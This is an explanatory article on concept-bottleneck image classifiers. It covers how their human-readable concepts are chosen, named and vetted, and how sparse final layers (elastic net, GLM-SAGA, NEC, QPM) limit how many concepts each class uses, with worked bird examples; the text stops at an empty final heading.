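# Sparse concept selection in concept-bottleneck models: global explanations, local explanations and user trust

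## What a concept-bottleneck classifier is and why its concepts are kept few

A concept-bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that works in two steps. It first scores an input on a list of concepts, meaning properties a person can name and check, such as "striped chest" or "red breast". It then computes the class from those scores alone. Most of the research uses images, very often of birds, but the design can also be applied to text. For example, Bogani, Debole and colleagues built a CBM that sorts emails into legitimate and fraudulent using concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request" (*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, 2026).

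The bottleneck in a concept-bottleneck model (CBM) is its list of concept scores. An ordinary image classifier passes large arrays of unnamed numbers from layer to layer, and nobody can tell from them why it chose a class. The last step of a CBM receives only named scores, which a person can read and change. Bogani and colleagues give the example of a model that fails to detect a bird's striped chest and so outputs the wrong species. When the user switches "striped chest" on, the model recomputes and outputs the right species. Changing a concept score in this way is called an intervention.

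Let x be the image and k the number of concepts. The concept predictor g turns x into k scores, the label predictor f turns those k scores into one score per class, and the prediction is f(g(x)). The concept predictor usually consists of a backbone, which is a large pretrained network that turns the image into a vector of features, and a small layer that turns those features into concept scores. The label predictor is usually a single linear layer. For each class, it multiplies every concept score by a weight and adds up the products. This layer is transparent, but De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) concede in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* that the step from image to concept remains a black box. The sum can therefore be easy to read even when its "crest" score responds to something other than crests.

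### An invented example

This example uses a made-up model with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. It has six concepts (red breast, black wings, conical bill, crest, long tail and white eye ring) and two classes, cardinal and tanager. The weights for cardinal are 2.0 for red breast, 1.5 for crest and 1.0 for conical bill. The weights for tanager are 2.0 for black wings, 1.5 for red breast and −1.0 for crest. All other weights are 0.

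One photograph scores 2.0 on red breast, 1.5 on crest, 0.5 on conical bill and −0.5 on black wings. Builders of recent CBMs normally standardise each concept's scores over the training images, so zero is the average and −0.5 means somewhat less evidence of black wings than in a typical picture. A concept's contribution to a class is its score multiplied by its weight for that class.

| Concept | Score | Cardinal weight | Contribution to cardinal | Tanager weight | Contribution to tanager |
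|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red breast | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Crest | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| Conical bill | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Black wings | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Class score | | | 6.75 | | 0.5 |

Cardinal gets 6.75 and tanager 0.5, so the model outputs "cardinal". Long tail and white eye ring have zero weight for both classes, so their scores can't affect this result.

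The weight columns in the table give a global explanation, which describes how the model treats a whole class. This model associates cardinals with a red breast, a crest and a conical bill in any photograph. The contribution columns give a local explanation, which describes one prediction. The two explanations can differ for the same concept. "Black wings" has the largest weight for tanager, but the concept lowers the tanager score in this photograph because the wings do not look black.

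### Training the two parts

Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, put a layer of 85 semantic attributes between the image and the animal class, and could recognise animals for which they had no training images. Neural networks that predicted the class directly from pixels soon became more accurate than such systems. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived this approach with modern networks, named it, and compared three ways of training f and g on images labelled with both concepts and classes.

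In independent training, g learns to predict the concept labels from the image, and f separately learns to predict the class from the true concept labels. When the model is in use, however, f receives g's imperfect scores, which it was not trained on. Sequential training removes this mismatch by training g first and then training f on g's outputs. Joint training fits both at once by minimising the class loss plus λ times the concept loss. If λ is small, the concept scores can move away from their labels where this helps classification. At λ = 0, the concept labels have no effect on training, and the result is an ordinary network.

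Koh and colleagues found that the bottleneck reduced accuracy in identifying bird species from photographs. The error rate was 24.0% with independent training, 24.3% with sequential training and 19.9% with joint training, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. On knee x-rays, where the task was to grade arthritis from ten clinical concepts, the sequential and joint models were slightly more accurate than the ordinary network.

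On the x-rays, a joint model with a very small λ got slightly worse when the experimenters replaced its concept scores with the true values. This suggests that joint training can produce scores that don't measure the concepts they are named for, a drawback that the accuracy figures don't show. Independent models improved the most with such corrections. Koh and colleagues also tried training an ordinary network first and then predicting the bird concepts from its internal features with a linear classifier. This gave a concept error of about 9%, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models.

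Much of the later work on sparse CBMs, in which most weights are zero, trains the layers sequentially. De Santis and colleagues freeze the backbone, fit the concept layer, freeze that too, and then fit a sparse linear layer on top. Anyone who wants few concepts can then refit the last layer at several levels of sparsity without changing what the concepts mean.

### The bird dataset

The bird photographs come from CUB, the usual test bed for CBMs. In *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, Wah, Branson and colleagues gathered 11,788 pictures of 200 species from Flickr and paid online workers to annotate them with 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups (belly colour has 15 options) and the positions of 15 body parts. Every attribute is visual, and most describe the colour, pattern or shape of a particular part, so they are close to ideal as concepts.

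The labels are noisy, though. A single worker with no expertise in birds supplied each one, and where one worker marked a belly red, another marked it rufous. Koh and colleagues therefore gave every bird of a species the majority label within that species for each attribute. They then dropped attributes that fewer than ten species had, which left 112 of the 312.

After this cleaning, males, females and young birds of a species all carry the same labels, even where they look different or the labelled part is out of view. A network can do well on these labels partly by recognising the species and reproducing its standard list of attributes, so high concept accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems that the network detects each attribute separately. Caltech also warns on the dataset's web page that CUB shares images with ImageNet, the large photo collection on which many backbones are pretrained,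 so a backbone may already have been trained on some of the test images.

### Scoring concepts without labels

Few datasets have annotations like CUB's, and for some years the need for them limited CBMs to a handful of tasks. Vision-language models offered a way to build CBMs without them. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the best-known one, CLIP, on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. One network turns the image into a vector and another turns the text into a vector of the same length. A batch of N pairs gives N² combinations of image and text. Training raises the similarity between the two vectors in the N matching combinations and lowers it in the rest.

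Images and texts thus share one space, so building a concept predictor takes almost no extra work. To score the concept "red breast", one embeds the phrase and the photograph and takes the product of the two vectors. *Clarity* (Panousis and Marcos, 2026) describes this as the standard recipe for CBMs without concept labels. The concept list can include anything that a person or a language model can write down.

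Panousis and Marcos note that models of this type typically use thousands of concepts, which makes the bottleneck hard to inspect. A high similarity score also doesn't guarantee that the concept is visible in the picture. A picture may score high for "red breast" because the phrase and the picture are both associated with cardinals, even if the breast is out of view.

### Reasons for using few

The simplest reason to keep the concepts few is that people have to read the explanation. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that explains a scene classifier's output "bedroom" as a weighted sum of 37 concepts, with weights ranging from +4.2 for bed to −0.1 for flower. Most participants in that study wanted no more than 32 concepts, and Bogani and colleagues gave their users six.

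Keeping the concepts few also makes them easier to check. Checking matters most when the concepts come from a network's own features, for instance through a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites those features as a few active units from a large dictionary. The units have no names, so any name given to one is at first a guess. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, recommend testing the guess by generating or editing images, for example to find out whether a unit tracks a colour or a shape. Both this testing and a person's review of the names are practical for a few dozen units but not for a dictionary of thousands. The review can also reveal a correctly named concept that the model uses for a bad reason, such as a background that happens to appear with one class.

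Concept scores can also carry information about the class that the concepts' meanings do not contain, a problem called leakage. *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) attributes it to graded scores, which can carry more information than a yes or a no. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) proves that even random concepts pass on everything a linear classifier could use once there are as many concepts as backbone features. Using fewer concepts reduces leakage but does not eliminate it.

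Removing concepts usually lowers accuracy, and a list that is too short may lack the one property that separates two species, so the smallest number of concepts is not necessarily the best. How far to cut is a trade-off that depends on what is being cut.

### Three quantities that can be small

"Few concepts" can mean that the whole concept set is small, that each class uses few concepts, or that few are used to classify a single image. A model can have few concepts in one sense but many in another.

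The concept set contains every concept in the bottleneck, which is six in the invented model. The larger the set, the more concepts there are to name and check. A small set does not guarantee short explanations. Srivastava and colleagues criticise an earlier method that cut the total number of concepts but kept a dense final layer, because every decision then involved the whole set. They add that a small set may leave out concepts that matter.

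Per-class sparsity means that each class has few non-zero weights, regardless of the image. Cardinal and tanager have three each, so their global explanations are short. The model as a whole can still use many concepts, since 200 species with three concepts each could draw on up to 600 different ones. The maximum is lower when there are few classes. A model with three classes and an average of five non-zero weights per class can use at most 15 concepts.

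De Santis and colleagues think that limiting each class to a few concepts is too strict when the images in a class look very different. In ImageNet, for example, peeled pineapples and pineapples in a field have the same label. The class needs many concepts to cover both, though any single image needs only a few of them.

Per-image sparsity addresses that case by switching on only a few concepts for each image, while keeping the weights in place for other images. If the invented model could use only its two highest-scoring concepts on the photograph above, it would keep red breast and crest and switch off the other four. Conical bill would still have its weight of 1.0 for the next cardinal, whose bill might be easier to see.

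Methods limit the number of concepts in different ways. Panousis and Marcos sort earlier methods by whether they make the concept scores sparse, the weight matrix sparse, or both. Stammer and colleagues select a compact set of concepts for the task, then let the model stop early on easy images, so that it uses more concepts on hard ones.

The builder of such a model therefore first collects candidate concepts, then limits how many each class and each image may use, and then checks the model's accuracy under those limits and whether the concepts match their names. Explanations of the whole model and of single predictions come after this check, because their quality depends on the concepts they use, and tests with users come last.

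## Choosing the candidate concepts

A CBM's explanations can contain only concepts from the candidate list. If "eye stripe" is missing, no later step can add it. A concept that just renames the class, such as "car" for automobiles, makes the explanation worthless if the model uses it. Builders get candidates from experts, language models, or the features of a network that already does the task.

### Lists from experts

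Experts know which properties separate the classes, and they name them in words their colleagues use. For example, a clinician could suggest "clustered brown dots" and "variegated pigmentation" for recognising melanoma (MIT News, *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions*). Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* that CBMs should support concept lists from experts, because one dataset can then serve users with different concepts.

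An expert-style list can be very short. For a user study with two similar sparrow species, Bogani and colleagues started from the 112 cleaned CUB attributes and kept those on which the species differ. Dropping those open to interpretation, such as the main colour of the body, left six, including "yellow nape" and "striped breast". Because CUB's labels apply to the whole species, they also had to discard photographs in which a relevant body part was hidden.

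The main drawback is the cost of labelling. An expert may also name properties that the images don't show clearly enough for a network to learn. Where concept labels already exist, as in some medical datasets, *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) still recommends using them, although its method was designed to work without them.

### Lists written by a language model

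That method, Label-free CBM, replaced the expert with the language model GPT-3. Oikarinen and colleagues asked GPT-3 for the most important features for recognising each class, the things most commonly seen around it, and its superclasses. The pooled answers were noisy, so they passed them through five filters. The table shows how the filters changed the list for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, deer and truck.

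| Filter | Removes a concept if | Removed for CIFAR-10 | Concepts left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 177 |
| Length | it has more than 30 characters | 3, such as "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" | 174 |
| Similarity to a class | its text similarity to a class name exceeds 0.85 | 10, such as "a cat" and "vehicle" | 164 |
| Similarity to another concept | its text similarity to a concept already listed exceeds 0.9 | 10, such as "the ocean" (the list had "the sea") | 154 |
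| Presence in the images | its five highest CLIP scores average below a cutoff | 7, such as "passengers" and "long legs" | 147 |
| Learnability | the trained concept score matches CLIP's score too poorly | 5, such as "a bed" and "a coffee mug" | 142 |

The presence filter depends on how well CLIP detects concepts in images. It removed "legs" and "long legs" from a dataset with many deer and horses, probably because CLIP responds weakly to the dataset's low-resolution images.

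Accuracy did not reflect the quality of the list. The CIFAR-10 model reached 86.3% with all the filters and 86.6% with none, but in the unfiltered model the three concepts with the largest weights for "automobile" were "cars", "car" and "a car". The contents of the list also depend partly on chance. When Oikarinen and colleagues had GPT-3 write the ImageNet list a second time, accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, but the explanations of individual images used partly different concepts.

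Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, put more effort into choosing among the candidates. Their method, LaBo, collected 500 GPT-3 sentences per class, split them into short phrases and deleted the class names. It then picked a subset C for each class, by default 50 phrases, that scored highest on

F(C) = α · (sum of D(c) over the chosen concepts) + β · (sum, over all candidates, of the similarity to the nearest chosen concept).

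D(c) measures how well concept c discriminates between classes. To compute it, LaBo averages the concept's CLIP score over the images of each class, rescales the averages so that they add up to one, and takes their negative entropy. D(c) is 0, its maximum, if one class has the whole score, and about −5.3 if 200 classes share it equally. The second sum rewards coverage, so once "long curved bill" is in the subset, "bill that curves down" adds almost nothing. Functions with such diminishing returns are called submodular. For these functions, a greedy search, which repeatedly adds the concept that raises the score most, provably comes within a constant factor of the best score.

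Averaged over 11 datasets, this selection reached 63.0% accuracy with one training image per class, against 59.2% for a random choice of phrases. With all the training data, the lead shrank to 85.7% against 85.1%. However, the discriminating phrases tended to be specific, and CLIP had more trouble recognising them. Yang and colleagues showed annotators the ten images that CLIP ranked highest for a concept and asked which ones it described. The annotators accepted 14.1% of the images for LaBo's concepts and 22.5% for randomly chosen ones. The set of concepts is also large, with 50 for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, or 50,000 in total.

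Recent papers still use these recipes, with newer models. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) applies similar filters to a list of chest x-ray concepts from GPT-4o, using a version of CLIP trained on medical images. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) reuses two of the original prompts with GPT-4, and *Concept Flow Models* (2026) includes a submodular selection like LaBo's among its five ways of choosing concepts.

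### Concepts discovered in a network's features

A language model given only the class names lists concepts without seeing the images. In concept discovery, the builder instead finds out what a trained network's features already distinguish and then looks for names. De Santis and colleagues expect such concepts to be easier to learn because the backbone already represents them. They add that a network may represent concepts that experts lack, and cite work in which chess grandmasters learned concepts extracted from the program AlphaZero. The risk is that a network that relies on image backgrounds will yield backgrounds as concepts.

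Units in an ordinary network often respond to several unrelated things, so builders usually train a sparse autoencoder to separate them. The autoencoder's hidden layer can have more than 100,000 units, so a language model usually names each unit from examples that activate it, as *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes.

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, found a way to name an autoencoder's hidden units with less work when the features come from CLIP. Each hidden unit has a decoder vector, which is what the unit adds to the reconstructed features when it is active. This vector lies in the space that CLIP's images and texts share, so their Discover-then-Name CBM (DN-CBM) compares it with the embeddings of the 20,000 most frequent English words and names the unit after the nearest word. The named units then serve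 directly as the bottleneck. Because the autoencoder is trained on a general collection of images, the same bottleneck works for several classification tasks.

In a user study, the units whose vectors lay close to the word that named them were the most consistent, meaning that their top images had something recognisable in common. Units far from any word often had no clear meaning. The names also depend on the vocabulary. When Rao and colleagues removed "bridge" from it, two bridge units were named "prague" and "lisbon" instead.

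Common words are too coarse for specialised tasks. De Santis and colleagues show a photograph of a great grey shrike that DN-CBM misclassified as a scissor-tailed flycatcher, mainly because of the concepts "colors", "kramer", "field", "beige" and "flea". DN-CBM's bottleneck is also large, with 4,096 or 8,192 units depending on the version of CLIP.

### The Mechanistic CBM, step by step

The Mechanistic CBM (M-CBM) of De Santis and colleagues starts from a classifier already trained on the task, which need not be CLIP. Let a be the backbone's feature vector for an image. The sparse autoencoder turns a into hidden activations h and then into a reconstruction â:

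h = ReLU(W₁(a − b₂) + b₁)

â = W₂h + b₂

Here W₁ and W₂ are learned weight matrices, b₁ and b₂ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training minimises the average over all training images of

‖a − â‖² + λ‖h‖₁.

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises the sum of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ balances the two terms. On CUB, the autoencoder had 512 hidden units, of which an average of 7.7 were active per image. No single setting worked for every dataset, so the researchers adjusted the size and λ each time and inspected the top images of some units by hand.

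**Pruning.** Many hidden units are dead, meaning that no training image activates them, and others respond only to a handful of images. M-CBM removes every unit that is active on fewer images than a cutoff. To set the cutoff, the experimenters fed the reconstructed features back into the original classifier and computed the recovered loss,

1 − (L(â) − L(a)) / (L(0) − L(a)),

where L is the classification loss on the given features. The value is 1 if the reconstruction serves as well as the real features and 0 if it serves no better than a vector of zeros. Pruning may lower it by about 1% at most.

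GPT-4.1 names each remaining unit after receiving ten images that activate it strongly and ten that do not activate it. Highlighting marks the regions of the activating images that contributed most. Of the non-activating images, five are random and five resemble the activating images as closely as possible, so that the name has to capture a fine difference, such as the colour of a wing bar, and not just "bird". The prompt forbids class names, and the request is repeated if the answer contains one.

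Two units often get almost the same name. M-CBM puts each name in a sentence that mentions the domain, compares the sentences with a text-embedding model, and merges names whose similarity is above 0.98.

**Annotation.** De Santis and colleagues have GPT-4.1 label up to 1,000 images per concept as showing the concept or not, because the names given to the hidden units are still guesses. DN-CBM would instead use the hidden units directly as concept scores. Up to 500 of the images activate the concept's unit strongly, and an equal number do not activate it. They show GPT-4.1 the images in grids of 25, next to a reference grid of the 25 images that activate the unit most.

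**Training the concept layer.** A new linear layer then learns to predict these labels from the backbone's features. Most pairs of image and concept have no label. Counting them as "absent" would teach the layer that a concept is missing from images nobody has checked, so the loss masks them:

L = (1/|Ω|) · Σ BCE(ẑ, z), summed over the pairs in Ω.

Ω is the set of labelled pairs, z is the label (1 or 0) and ẑ is the predicted probability. The binary cross-entropy (BCE) is −log ẑ when the concept is present and −log(1 − ẑ) when it is absent. The loss also gives extra weight to the "present" labels of rare concepts. The finished model no longer contains the autoencoder, and a sparse final layer turns the new concept scores into classes.

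Annotating a concept costs about $0.14 and naming it costs about $0.02. The table multiplies these prices by the number of concepts in the final list. ISIC2018 is a set of about 10,000 close-up photographs of skin lesions in seven classes.

| Dataset | Classes | Hidden units | Final concepts | Annotation | Naming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 200 | 512 | 278 | $39 | $6 |
| ISIC2018 | 7 | 512 | 73 | $10 | $1 |
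| ImageNet | 1,000 | 8,192 | 2,648 | $371 | $53 |

### How well the model learns its concepts

De Santis and colleagues compared M-CBM with Srivastava and colleagues' VLG-CBM, in which a language model lists the concepts and an object detector, GroundingDINO, finds them in the images. The original VLG-CBM looks for each concept only in images of the class it was written for, which leaks the class into the concept labels. De Santis and colleagues therefore used a variant that looks for every concept in every image.

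The measure was ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the concept gets a higher concept score than a randomly chosen image without it. Random guessing gives 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%. For example, if two birds with a red breast score 2.0 and 0.4, and two without score 1.0 and −0.5, the bird with the red breast scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 75%.

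| Average ROC-AUC | CUB | CUB, worst tenth of concepts | ISIC2018 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLG-CBM variant | 62.0% | 45.6% | 73.4% | too costly to run |
| M-CBM with GPT-4.1 | 90.0% | 79.1% | 80.6% | 88.9% |
| M-CBM with an open model | 74.5% | 58.1% | 74.4% | 71.0% |

Discovered concepts are only one possible cause of M-CBM's lead on CUB (90% against 62%), because each method is tested on its own concepts, against labels from its own annotator. In the run in the last row, the open model InternVL3.5 replaced GPT-4.1 for naming and annotation, while the autoencoder stayed the same. More than half of the lead on CUB disappeared, and nearly all of it on ISIC2018, so much of M-CBM's advantage seems to come from the model that writes the names and labels. InternVL3.5 also gave vaguer names, which led to more merging and left 195 concepts for CUB instead of 278.

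These labels are far from perfect. When De Santis and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's labels with CUB's human labels on 293 attributes, 69.5% matched. The figure was 65.9% without the reference grid and 74.0% with one image per request. CUB's own labels are noisy, so the differences between these figures are more informative than the figures themselves. Sending one image per request would have raised the cost of labelling ImageNet from $370 to $9,250.

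In another test, the experimenters replaced five of the 25 reference images with pictures of a different attribute. GPT-4.1 then wrongly accepted 23.2% of the images showing that other attribute and 19.8% of ordinary negatives, a difference that was not statistically significant. The annotator evidently relies more on the name than on the pictures. This protects the labels from a few stray images, but if the name is wrong, the new layer learns what the name describes instead of what the unit had detected.

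### Choosing a set that can rebuild the features

Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, also start from a sparse autoencoder, trained on CLIP's features, but they use its units only to suggest concepts. In their method, PCBM-ReD, one model describes the images that most activate a unit, and a language model condenses the descriptions into candidate concepts. The language model then scores the candidates, giving high scores only to those that are visible, help tell classes apart and don't describe a shortcut such as the background.

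A greedy search picks the final set from the remaining candidates. It approximates the CLIP vector of each sample image as a weighted sum of the chosen concepts' text vectors, and at each step adds the concept that most reduces the total squared error. It skips any concept whose vector is already a weighted sum of the vectors chosen so far. Unlike LaBo's discriminability score, the search doesn't use class labels.

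In Gong and colleagues' tests of PCBM-ReD on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CUB, accuracy levelled off at about 300 concepts, and 50 already gave reasonable results. Accuracy fell when the concepts came from an image encoder other than the model's own, which supports matching the concept list to the encoder. In a study with 39 volunteers, PCBM-ReD's explanations got better ratings than those from a list written without access to the images. But a set of concepts chosen to reconstruct the image features also preserves the class information in them, so high accuracy is weak evidence that the concepts are named correctly.

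Other recent methods combine concept sources or build the concept list gradually. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory describes CB-SAE (2026), which combines concepts discovered by a sparse autoencoder with predefined ones. Stammer and colleagues add concepts in rounds, guided by the current predictor's errors.

### Signs of a bad list

Some candidate concepts can't be seen in an image. De Santis and colleagues found "warm to the touch" in a language model's list for skin lesions, and LaBo produced "generally not painful" for one type of lesion. CLIP still gives such phrases a score, which can help classification through association alone. Tapli and colleagues see some value in non-visual concepts because context and abstract relations can matter. This is reasonable for context that a photograph can show, such as a shoreline behind a bird, but not for temperature.

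Other concepts are visible in principle but absent from the data. The skin-lesion list also contained "medical report". In the VLG-CBM variant, the absence of a "large black spider" counted in favour of the great grey shrike. If no picture contains a spider, the spider score should be nearly constant and have no influence, so if it does influence the result, it must be tracking something else.

Concepts can include the class name in a less obvious form. A similarity filter removes "a cat", but Label-free CBM still gave "groom" as a reason for "bridegroom". PCBM-ReD explained a passion flower by the "unique corona structures of Passiflora genus", and Passiflora is the flower's Latin name. LaBo's concepts for the Barberton daisy included "named after the city of barberton", which also describes something an image can't show.

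The name given to a discovered concept may be a wrong guess. The main concepts in DN-CBM's explanation for one melanoma were named "magnesium" and "ted". M-CBM produced some puzzling skin-tone concepts for moles, probably because the highlighting covered the skin around the mole and GPT-4.1 overinterpreted it.

Tapli and colleagues propose a score for testing a whole list of concepts before any training. For each image, they take the 100 highest concept scores, convert them to probabilities and compute the entropy. A low value means a few concepts stand out, and the maximum is about 4.61. On 100 ImageNet classes with the vision-language model SAIL, a GPT-3 list scored 3.66, terms from Roman law 4.50 and random strings 4.57.

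However, the score depends heavily on the vision-language model. With CLIP, the GPT-3 list and the Roman law terms both scored 4.48. On CUB, the Roman law terms even scored better with CLIP (4.42) than the real bird attributes did (4.46). The evidence that the score can filter irrelevant concepts out of a mixed list is also weak. Tapli and colleagues made a list that was one quarter random words and removed concepts according to the score. Random words made up 17.9% of the removals, compared with 13.7% when they removed concepts at random, although random removal should average 25%.

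### A procedure for vetting a list

No automatic filter catches all of these faults, so it is sensible to run the filters first and then have people review the shorter list.

1. Delete class names, along with their synonyms, Latin names and fragments. Text similarity finds the obvious cases, and someone who knows the field has to find the rest.
2. Merge duplicates, and read the pairs just above and below the threshold. Opposites such as "long tail" and "short tail" can have similar embeddings.
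3. Ask of each concept whether a person could confirm it from the image alone. Delete it if not, however true it is of the class.
4. Look at the images with the highest scores for the concept, and at some with middling scores. Rename the concept if the images share something other than what the name says, and delete it if they share nothing. After renaming, annotate again.
5. Label a few dozen images per concept by hand, including difficult ones, and compute ROC-AUC against these labels. This avoids grading the model with its own annotator. A value near 50% means that the score doesn't measure the concept.
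6. List the pairs of classes that the model confuses most and check that at least one concept separates each pair. If none does, ask an expert what to add, and put the new concept through the same checks.

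## Limiting how many concepts each class uses

Once the concept list is fixed, the label predictor determines how many concepts each class uses. An ordinary linear layer gives every concept some weight for every class. With M-CBM's 278 bird concepts and 200 species, that makes 55,600 weights, too many to read.

Showing people only the largest weights of such a layer can mislead them about the model, because the small weights add up. Srivastava and colleagues cut several CBMs for CUB down to the five largest weights per class. This changed 81% of predictions for LaBo, 49% for Label-free CBM, whose last layer is already fairly sparse, and 0.12% for their own VLG-CBM, which was trained to use about five concepts per class. A short list of concepts therefore describes the model only if the model was trained to work with a short list. Builders limit the number of concepts either by penalising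 the weights during training or by solving a separate problem that assigns a few features to each class.

### Penalised regression

The first approach treats the last layer as a regression problem. The backbone and the concept layer stay frozen, so each image is just a list of concept scores z with a class label y. The elastic net chooses the weights W and offsets b that minimise

average of CE(Wz + b, y) + λ · [α · Σ|w| + (1 − α) · ½ · Σw²].

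CE is the cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. The two sums run over all the weights, and the first is the L1 term and the second the L2 term. λ sets the strength of the whole penalty, and α, between 0 and 1, divides it between the two terms. The concept scores need to be standardised first, because otherwise a concept with a small numerical range would need a large weight, which would increase the penalty.

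Only the L1 term produces exact zeros. The L2 term pushes each weight toward zero in proportion to its size, so the push fades as the weight shrinks and many tiny values remain. The L1 term's push is αλ at any size, so a concept's weight stays at zero if increasing it would reduce the classification loss by less than αλ per unit of weight.

The training algorithm puts this into practice with a threshold. After each ordinary gradient step, it moves every weight towards zero by a fixed amount t and sets any weight smaller than t to exactly zero. With t = 0.1, a weight of 0.50 becomes 0.40, −0.30 becomes −0.20, and 0.07 becomes 0. (The L2 term also divides the surviving weights by a number slightly above 1.)

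Statisticians had used the elastic net for years, but the existing programs were too slow for large image datasets. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) introduced GLM-SAGA, a faster program that runs on a graphics card. It processes the images in small batches. To reduce the noise in each batch's gradient estimate, it subtracts the gradients it stored for the same images on the previous pass and adds the average of all stored gradients. Then it takes the step and applies the threshold. Storing a full gradient for each of a million images would take too much memory, but in a linear model the gradient is the image's prediction error multiplied by its scores, so GLM-SAGA needs to store only one number per image and class.

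GLM-SAGA computes a series of models called the regularisation path. It begins at the smallest λ that keeps all weights at zero, then lowers λ in 100 steps to a thousandth of that value, starting each fit from the previous solution. As λ falls, concepts enter the model one after another, and accuracy usually rises. The builder then picks one model from the path. Wong and colleagues took the sparsest model whose validation accuracy was within 5% of the best.

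On 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with 2,048 features each, computing the path took 33 minutes, compared with almost 13 hours for the standard program on an ordinary processor. With only 1,000 images, the standard program was faster. Computing the path for ImageNet took about six hours.

Wong and colleagues applied this to the unnamed features of ordinary networks. When they replaced the dense last layer of a ResNet-50, a common image network, with a sparse one, its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 74.0% to 72.2%. When they kept only the ten largest weights for each class, accuracy was 69.8% with the sparse layer and 58.5% with the dense one.

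Researchers soon adopted sparse last layers for CBMs. De Santis and colleagues trace this practice to the post-hoc CBMs of Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2023), which added a concept layer to an already trained network. In Label-free CBM, Oikarinen and colleagues used GLM-SAGA with α = 0.99, which made the penalty almost entirely L1, and chose λ to leave 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class. These made up between 0.7% and 15% of all weights, depending on the size of the concept list. M-CBM (2026) uses the same solver and α but is designed to give much shorter explanations.

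### Counting the concepts per class

"Sparse" meant something different in each of these papers, which made their accuracies hard to compare. Srivastava and colleagues therefore proposed the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of non-zero weights per class:

NEC = (number of non-zero weights in W) / (number of classes).

In the invented bird model, cardinal and tanager have three non-zero weights each, so the NEC is 6 / 2 = 3. Tanager's negative weight on crest also counts. A dense layer over the same six concepts would have an NEC of 6.

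Srivastava and colleagues compute 50 points on the path, take the one with an NEC closest to 5 and set its smallest nonzero weights to zero until the NEC is exactly 5. They chose 5 as their main setting because a user can easily look through that many concepts.

NEC is an average, so it can hide differences between classes. Most classes in their CUB and Places365 models had about five non-zero weights, but a few had clearly more. NEC also counts a weight of 0.001 the same as a weight of 2.0, and it doesn't depend on the image. De Santis and colleagues later proposed the number of contributing concepts (NCC), which measures contributions on individual images instead.

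### Assigning features by discrete optimisation

In *QPM*, Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) introduced the Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model (QPM), which has no penalty to tune. Its builder sets the number of features in advance, typically 50 for the whole model and 5 for each class. Each assigned feature has weight 1 and all others have weight 0, so a class score is the sum of the values of its assigned features.

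QPM starts from an ordinary trained network, such as a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features. It has two sets of yes-or-no unknowns: s_d is 1 if the model keeps feature d, and W_cd is 1 if class c uses feature d. The optimisation maximises

Σ A_cd · W_cd · s_d − Σ R_de · s_d · s_e + Σ b_d · s_d

where the first sum runs over all classes and features, the second over all pairs of features d and e, and the third over all features. There are three constraints:

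- Σ s_d = 50, so the model keeps exactly 50 features.
- Σ W_cd · s_d = 5 for every class c.
- Σ W_cd · W_kd · s_d < 5 for every pair of classes c and k, so no two classes have the same five features.

A_cd is the correlation, over the training images, between the value of feature d and membership of class c. The first sum therefore rewards giving each class features that have high values on its images. R_de measures how similarly features d and e correlate with the classes, and subtracting it discourages keeping redundant features. The solver ignores all but the strongest similarities. The last term, b_d, is a bonus for features with another desirable property, which by default is responding to a small region of the image.

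Suppose a bird dataset has four candidate features. The model may keep three of them and assign two of those three to each class.

| Feature | Correlation with cardinal | Correlation with tanager |
|---|---|---|
| Red breast | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Red belly | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Crest | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Black wings | −0.2 | 0.6 |

Without the similarity term, the best choice is red breast, red belly and black wings. Cardinal gets the two red features (1.2) and tanager gets black wings and one red feature (1.1), for a total of 2.3. But the two red features have identical correlations, so their similarity is 1. The similarity term counts the pair in both orders and subtracts 2, leaving 0.3. Choosing red breast, crest and black wings instead gives 1.1 + 1.1 = 2.2, with nothing to subtract if the other similarities are low enough to ignore. The model then distinguishes the two birds by crest and black wings.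 Replacing red breast with red belly would give the same score.

The optimization problem has hundreds of thousands of unknowns. Norrenbrock and colleagues solve it with commercial software, adding constraints on individual classes only where a solution breaks them. This usually took less than four hours for the bird and car datasets and about 11 hours for ImageNet. The solution is not quite optimal, but this seems harmless. On CUB, the bird dataset, three more days of computation improved the objective by 0.5%, but the resulting model was 0.1 percentage points less accurate.

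### Fine-tuning with the assignment fixed

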